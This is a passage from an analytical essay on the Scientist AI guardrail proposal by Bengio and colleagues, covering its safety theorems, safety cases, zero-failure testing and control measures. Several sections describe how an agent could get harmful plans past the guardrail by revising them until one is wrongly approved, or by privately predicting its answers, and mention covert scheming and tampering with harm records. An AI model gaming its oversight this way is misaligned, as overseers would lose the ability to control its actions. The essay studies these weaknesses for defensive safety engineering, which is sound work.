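Designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of that event by a set amount or more, compared with withholding it. (Doubling a small probability raises its log-odds by about 0.7.) Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of the event above a second limit, compared with never answering. The exact posterior, not the predictor, supplies the probabilities for this judgement. Their theorem is

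probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All the predictors that random initialization could produce can be sorted into bands with similar losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

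The proof only averages over the bands, and the paper calls the theorem algebraic once one assumes a finite C exists. The substantive claim is that both factors are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each. If each of these 10,000 errors occurs in 1 percent of predictions and the errors are independent, the share of predictions with all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

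Independence matters here because a predictor that has never learned to recognize slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1 percent of predictors had this blind spot, R would be at least 1 percent. Such a predictor would meet the paper's definition of dangerous even without a hidden goal.

An appendix replaces independence with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each possible query. Suppose the space has a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those 10,000 dimensions account for 1 percent of its squared length on average. If an arrow is dangerous only when that share reaches 2 percent, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of dangerous arrows below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. According to the appendix, this advantage can disappear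 if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes. Real networks don't spread their errors evenly, and prior-fitted networks concentrate them on a small share of inputs. Such errors aren't necessarily harmful, but the calculation can't supply a realistic value of R because it assumes an even spread.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal about the consequences of answers. Training can still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they share features that make training easier. Bengio and colleagues expect this effect to be limited, but acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. They suggest that red teams look for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Such a search could refute a claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. Random sampling is little help because a randomly initialized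 network almost never has as low a loss as a trained one.

These two factors are also why Bengio and colleagues think the bound survives an imperfect posterior. The theorem applies at every step of training, including before convergence. In their view, limited computation makes a predictor less accurate but gives it no incentive to steer the world, so its errors should not systematically favor a harmful plan. This is a reasonable argument against hidden goals, but it doesn't show that the predictor's risk estimates are accurate enough for a guardrail.

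For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper offers a simpler result in the limit of unlimited computation. If the predictor converges to the exact posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior is safe, the whole system becomes safe. But a guardrail can fail even with the exact posterior. Suppose it permits any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1, and 100 answers each raise it by 0.05. If the effects add up, a risk of 0.1 percent becomes 13 percent. The main argument also requires the guardrail to be safe with the exact posterior. Otherwise, predictors very close to that posterior would generally be unsafe too, and R could not be small.

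### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Most errors measured in amortized networks are of this kind. Even without coordination, a single badly underestimated risk could let a catastrophic action through, and the theorem isn't meant to limit how often that happens.

They also exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, manipulated data or priors, larger agents built around the predictor, and interactions between predictors. Their theorems don't establish whether the exact posterior, given the available data, would reflect the relevant dangers.

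LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, repeats several of these limits and describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In it, LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring other advanced AI systems. That claim is much stronger, because a guardrail for another AI system has to cope with honest mistakes and possibly with adversarial queries, which the argument leaves out.

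### Objections and replies

Both formal arguments require the truth to be among the candidate theories. The 2024 paper gives an example of what can happen when it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidates are a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time and one that lands heads 30 percent of the time. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the posterior favours the first candidate by about 4,800 to 1. A later run of tails can reverse this, and the posterior never settles. The posterior could settle on the closest candidate in the weighing example, but here both candidates are equally close to the truth.

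The 2026 paper's reply is that its theories can be written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length, so a correct one should be expressible. The true theory would then have a positive prior weight, but that weight may be tiny because the prior falls exponentially with a theory's length. If the weight halves with every extra bit, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰. For the 2024 bound to hold with 99 percent probability, the cut-off would have to be below about 10⁻³². The list would then include extremely implausible theories, and no known test could check the weights a network assigns to theories at that scale. As a possible solution, Bengio and colleagues suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations instead of complete theories, which they describe as an open problem.

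A bound based on so many pessimistic theories might block almost every useful action. The 2024 paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence against overly pessimistic theories. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, for example if it delays the evacuation of people below a leaking dam. The 2026 paper acknowledges this and analyzes only cases where withholding an answer is the cautious choice.

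An agent constrained by the guardrail might also search it for weak points. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 100,000 variants of a harmful plan, an agent that tries 100,000 random variants has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Assumption 4.13 doesn't help much because it describes one fixed distribution of queries, and an agent that learns from rejections changes that distribution.

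*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* responds that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks and can reason for longer about suspicious queries. The 2026 paper adds that its predictor would treat a malicious instruction in a document as something somebody wrote, not as a command, though it claims only partial protection. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls. This reply is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the posterior always being right.

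The probabilities might also refer to something other than truth. Most training text records what people say, so the predictor might learn to interpret "X is true" as "people would say X". Convergence to the posterior would not correct this, because the posterior would then be the probability that people would say X. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many measurements, paraphrases and contradictory claims more simply than separate habits of speech can. They describe this as a premise that needs testing, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent when the same claim is reworded.

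Some questions have no single right answer, even for an exact Bayesian. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder asking how likely a startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10 percent may come true by discouraging them, and a forecast of 90 percent may come true by attracting enough money. Choosing between these forecasts means choosing an outcome, and a capable system could learn to exploit that freedom.

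The 2026 paper leaves the choice to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. Under a mild condition, this set is an interval. One end is the probability of success if the system gives no answer, and the other is the forecast that repeated consultation would settle on. If the startup had a 30 percent chance of success without a forecast, and repeated consultation settled on 10 percent, the system would report 10 to 30 percent. The system would still have to estimate how people would react to each possible answer, so approximation errors could shift both ends of the interval.

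## What evidence would a safety case need?

The theorems behind Scientist AI don't establish whether a guardrail running a particular trained network is accurate enough to use. Engineers in several safety-critical industries answer that kind of question with a safety case. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list its three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

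*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the form to advanced AI. Developers argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a stated setting and period, and an evaluator, such as a regulator, assesses the argument. "Unlikely" means that the probability is below a fixed limit, such as 0.1 percent. The paper recommends lower limits for worse outcomes.

### How much confidence can a case carry?

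A developer can claim that a risk is below 0.1 percent and still doubt the argument for that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. If the argument has a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the risk would be 10 percent if it isn't, the overall risk is about 0.6 percent, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

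Barrett and Fox's team examined a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95 percent confident that all seven held, they needed to be about 99.3 percent confident in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They thought such figures would be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. Separate arguments for the same claim could help. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 1 percent.

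Experience so far is discouraging. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. They judged the test results moderate evidence about the tested tasks, but only weak evidence about what the model could do in deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops an example case for a company called RobotCorp, but the case was too immature for anyone to estimate confidence in it, and nobody had yet gathered the evidence for its new claims about control measures. Buhl and colleagues say researchers can't yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI.

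### Four claims about a guardrail

Suppose an AI agent proposes actions, and a guardrail based on an amortized network blocks those with an estimated probability of harm above 1 percent. The developer wants to claim that it will almost never approve an action whose real risk is above that threshold. Four supporting claims would be enough:

- The model and prior are adequate, so the exact posterior would recognize the relevant dangers.
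- The network is close to the exact posterior on the queries it will meet.
- The network's remaining errors rarely make a dangerous action look safe.
- The system recognizes queries that are too unfamiliar for the network to answer reliably.

If the four were independent, 95 percent confidence in all of them together would require 98.7 percent in each.

Even then, the small risks of many approved actions could add up. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the system's outputs, or keeping a running total. But a running total depends on the same estimates, so if the network understates every risk tenfold, the total will grow ten times too slowly.

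A developer could support the claim about the model and prior by removing the records of past accidents from the data and checking whether the exact posterior would have indicated the risk. This is feasible for a narrow simulator with a known likelihood, but not for a prior over theories written in ordinary language, where nobody can compute the exact posterior.

More data won't always help either. In their 2024 paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues describe two theories, one about when harm occurs and the other about when harm is recorded. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. Their predictions differ only for actions that corrupt the records, which may be the most dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest continuing to consider both theories and treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

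To show that the network is close to the exact posterior, a safety case needs reference posteriors for realistic queries. These exist for small priors, such as the one Hülskamp and colleagues tested, and for scientific models with a known likelihood, but not for ordinary-language questions about the world.

For the claim about dangerous errors, developers would have to measure underestimates of risk separately on dangerous actions, because average calibration results can hide them. In Bengio and colleagues' game with exploding rewards, a guardrail with a cut-off near 1, which keeps only the most likely theories, overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But the overestimates came from safer actions, and when the true probability of an explosion was 50 percent, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk. The game used an exact posterior, so a network would add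 its own errors to these.

To show that the system recognizes unfamiliar queries, a safety case would need detection rates for many kinds of unfamiliarity. The COVID-19 experiment produced such rates for three faults in a simulator, but there are no comparable figures for a guardrail that reads plans in ordinary language. Clymer and colleagues recommend widening a system's use in small steps, so that developers can see failures become more frequent before they are common enough to coincide. They warn that this doesn't work for failures with a shared cause, which can happen all at once.

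### Test problems with known posteriors

Researchers can make up for some of the missing references by writing problems with known answers. For example, suppose 1 percent of pumps have a worn seal. A pump with a worn seal has a 20 percent chance of failing on its next run, compared with 0.1 percent for any other pump. A sensor gives a warning for 90 percent of worn seals and 5 percent of sound ones. After a warning, the exact probability is 15 percent for a worn seal and 3.2 percent for failure, so the guardrail should block the run.

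A program could generate millions of such problems with different numbers, wording and irrelevant details. It could include many rare risks, where average loss is a poor measure of accuracy, and compare the network's probability with the exact one as a ratio. It could even include problems that are too hard to solve. For the lamp wired to 100 switches, someone who chooses the combination first and then designs the wiring knows the exact posterior without computing it.

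Researchers could use the exploding game to test a whole guardrail in the same way, by replacing the guardrail's exact posterior with a trained network and counting the additional explosions.

The main weakness is that real queries don't come with stated probabilities. A network might do well on pumps and badly on maintenance reports, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case found it hard to support this kind of inference from test tasks to deployment. A bad result would be more informative than a good one, because if a network understates the pump's risk a hundredfold, there is little reason to trust it where the probabilities are harder to work out.

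### Three million tests

Let p be the share of queries on which the guardrail wrongly approves an action. The chance that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5 percent when pN is about 3. After N tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure, drawn from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes such testing as well established in engineering, where a single run can be very expensive.

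A rate of one in a million may still be too high. A guardrail with that rate has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong approval in a million actions. If every wrong approval could be catastrophic, keeping that chance below the example limit of 0.1 percent would require a rate of one in a billion, and three billion tests to demonstrate it.

One failure among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the developer would need 4.7 million tests instead of three million. If the developer retrains the network to correct the failure, they have a different network and must start the count again with fresh tests.

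Each test also needs a correct answer to compare with. A long MCMC run in the study of animal diets took up to an hour, and at that speed three million reference answers would take about 340 years on one machine. Real outcomes are a poor substitute, because 19 out of 20 wrong approvals of actions with a 5 percent risk would look like successes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists this kind of undetected failure among the pessimistic explanations for a clean record, and calls for additional evidence to rule them out.

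Developers can run fewer tests by concentrating on dangerous queries. If one query in 1,000 is dangerous, they only have to show that the guardrail approves fewer than one in 1,000 of the dangerous queries, which takes about 3,000 tests. But they have to know how common dangerous queries are, and the test queries must resemble the dangerous ones in deployment.

The 3/N rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but similar queries tend to fail together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. Suppose the failure rate is one in a million, and each failure has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. The guardrail then has a 74 percent chance of passing three million tests in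 a row, compared with 5 percent if the tests were independent. Lowering that chance to 5 percent would take about 30 million tests. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

Forecasting may reduce the number of tests needed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, scored each test query by how likely it was to produce an unwanted output, even if a single sample didn't produce one. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For a guardrail, the score could be how close the estimate for a dangerous action comes to the threshold.

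This kind of forecast is weaker than a bound. Across the misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst case 34 percent of the time. It also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the worst queries continue the trend of the ten highest scores, which would not reveal an isolated blind spot.

### When an agent chooses the queries

An agent that searches for approved actions breaks the assumption of a shared distribution, because the guardrail's answers affect which queries it receives. Suppose every plan that would reach the agent's goal has a true 5 percent risk of harm. The guardrail estimates the log-odds of harm with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5, so most of its estimates of the odds are within a factor of 1.6 of the truth. If it approves plans whose estimated risk is below 1 percent, it wrongly approves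 about one in 2,000 of these.

On randomly chosen plans, that is a failure rate of 0.05 percent. If the agent revises its plan until the guardrail approves it, and the errors on different versions are independent, it has a 38 percent chance of getting an approval within 1,000 versions and a 99 percent chance within 10,000. Every plan it carries out on this task is one the guardrail approved by mistake. The developer's test result was correct, but it measured the failure rate on randomly chosen plans rather than on plans revised until they were approved.

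The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive. It only has to prefer plans that achieve its goal, discard those the guardrail blocks, and keep trying. Training can have the same effect over a longer period if it rewards the agent for getting actions approved.

Developers could instead test the agent and guardrail together, counting each complete task as one test. The 3/N rule would then apply to tasks, but only for that agent and that amount of search, so a more capable agent or a longer search would require new tests.

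Clymer and colleagues recommend a more cautious approach for arguments about control measures. Developers assume that the AI system will pursue its best available strategy for causing harm, and a red team tries to find that strategy and show that it fails. This avoids any assumption about how queries are distributed, but the developer must then argue that the red team searches at least roughly as well as the AI system, which becomes harder as AI systems improve.

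Limiting the number of attempts also helps. Clymer and colleagues suggest locking users out for longer after each failed attempt to get around a model's safeguards, as phones do after a wrong PIN. With ten attempts, the agent in the example would have only a 0.5 percent chance of getting a plan approved. But if the agent can predict the guardrail's answers, it can search through plans privately and submit only the one most likely to pass.

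### Safety margins and abstention

A developer can allow for errors by setting the threshold for blocking actions well below the level of risk that is unacceptable. The table continues the example, and its last column shows the downside for useful actions with a real risk of 0.2 percent, which a perfect guardrail with a 1 percent threshold would approve.

| Threshold for blocking | Chance of approving at least one of 10,000 plans with a 5% risk | Share of actions with a 0.2% risk that it blocks |
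|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | practically zero | 92% |

Even if the threshold were halved, an agent that tries a million plans would still have a 73 percent chance of getting one through. The margin has to cover the largest error the agent can find, which is bigger than the typical error and grows with the amount of search.

The figures also depend on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose that one harmful plan in 10,000 uses a method the network never learned to recognize, so the network assigns it almost no risk. Every threshold in the table would let that plan through, and an agent that tried enough random plans would eventually find one. A margin therefore protects well against many small errors but poorly against a few very large ones. The errors of prior-fitted networks are concentrated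 on a small share of inputs, which suggests that a developer should not assume a normal distribution.

The guardrail can also abstain when its estimate is very uncertain or the query looks unfamiliar. *AI Safety* describes several possible responses to this: additional controls, a request for a revised plan, a human decision, or a safe fallback. Abstention makes the safety case easier in one respect, because the network has to be accurate only on the queries it answers.

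People must review the queries on which the guardrail abstains. If it abstains on 1 percent of a million actions, they have 10,000 to judge. Alert fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust in automation are among the ways such oversight can fail, according to the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case. Abstention also doesn't catch answers that are confidently wrong. An agent that keeps searching until the guardrail approves a plan without abstaining will find those errors.

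### Expensive checks on flagged queries

A developer can check flagged queries with a slower, more accurate method before allowing the action. If the guardrail flags 10,000 queries and each takes an hour of MCMC, 100 machines can check them all in about four days.

The benefit depends on how good both the flags and the slow method are. Suppose the flags catch 99 percent of the network's dangerous errors, and the slow method corrects 95 percent of those. About 6 percent of the errors remain, so an error rate of one in 10,000 becomes one in 170,000. To reduce the rate a thousandfold, the flags and the slow method would each have to miss fewer than one error in 1,000.

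Developers should also check a random sample of the approved queries that nothing flagged. If they check 10,000 and find no dangerous errors, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the rate of such errors. The agent chose these queries, so the sample reflects the effect of its search, which no test set prepared in advance can do. The monitoring in *AI Safety* would suit this purpose because it receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and gives the agent no feedback to learn from. The bound applies only to the period of the sample, and the agent may later find a new weakness. The check may also come too late to prevent harm unless the system delays each sampled action until the check is complete.

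All of these checks need a slow method that is right where the network is wrong. When the likelihood is computable, importance sampling and MCMC can often provide one. For questions in ordinary language, the main candidates are longer reasoning by the same predictor and an answer from another model, and both may share the network's mistakes. Clymer and colleagues suggest training separate monitors on different data so that their mistakes coincide less often. Developers can verify that this works only on queries with known answers, though the paper expects verification to be easy.
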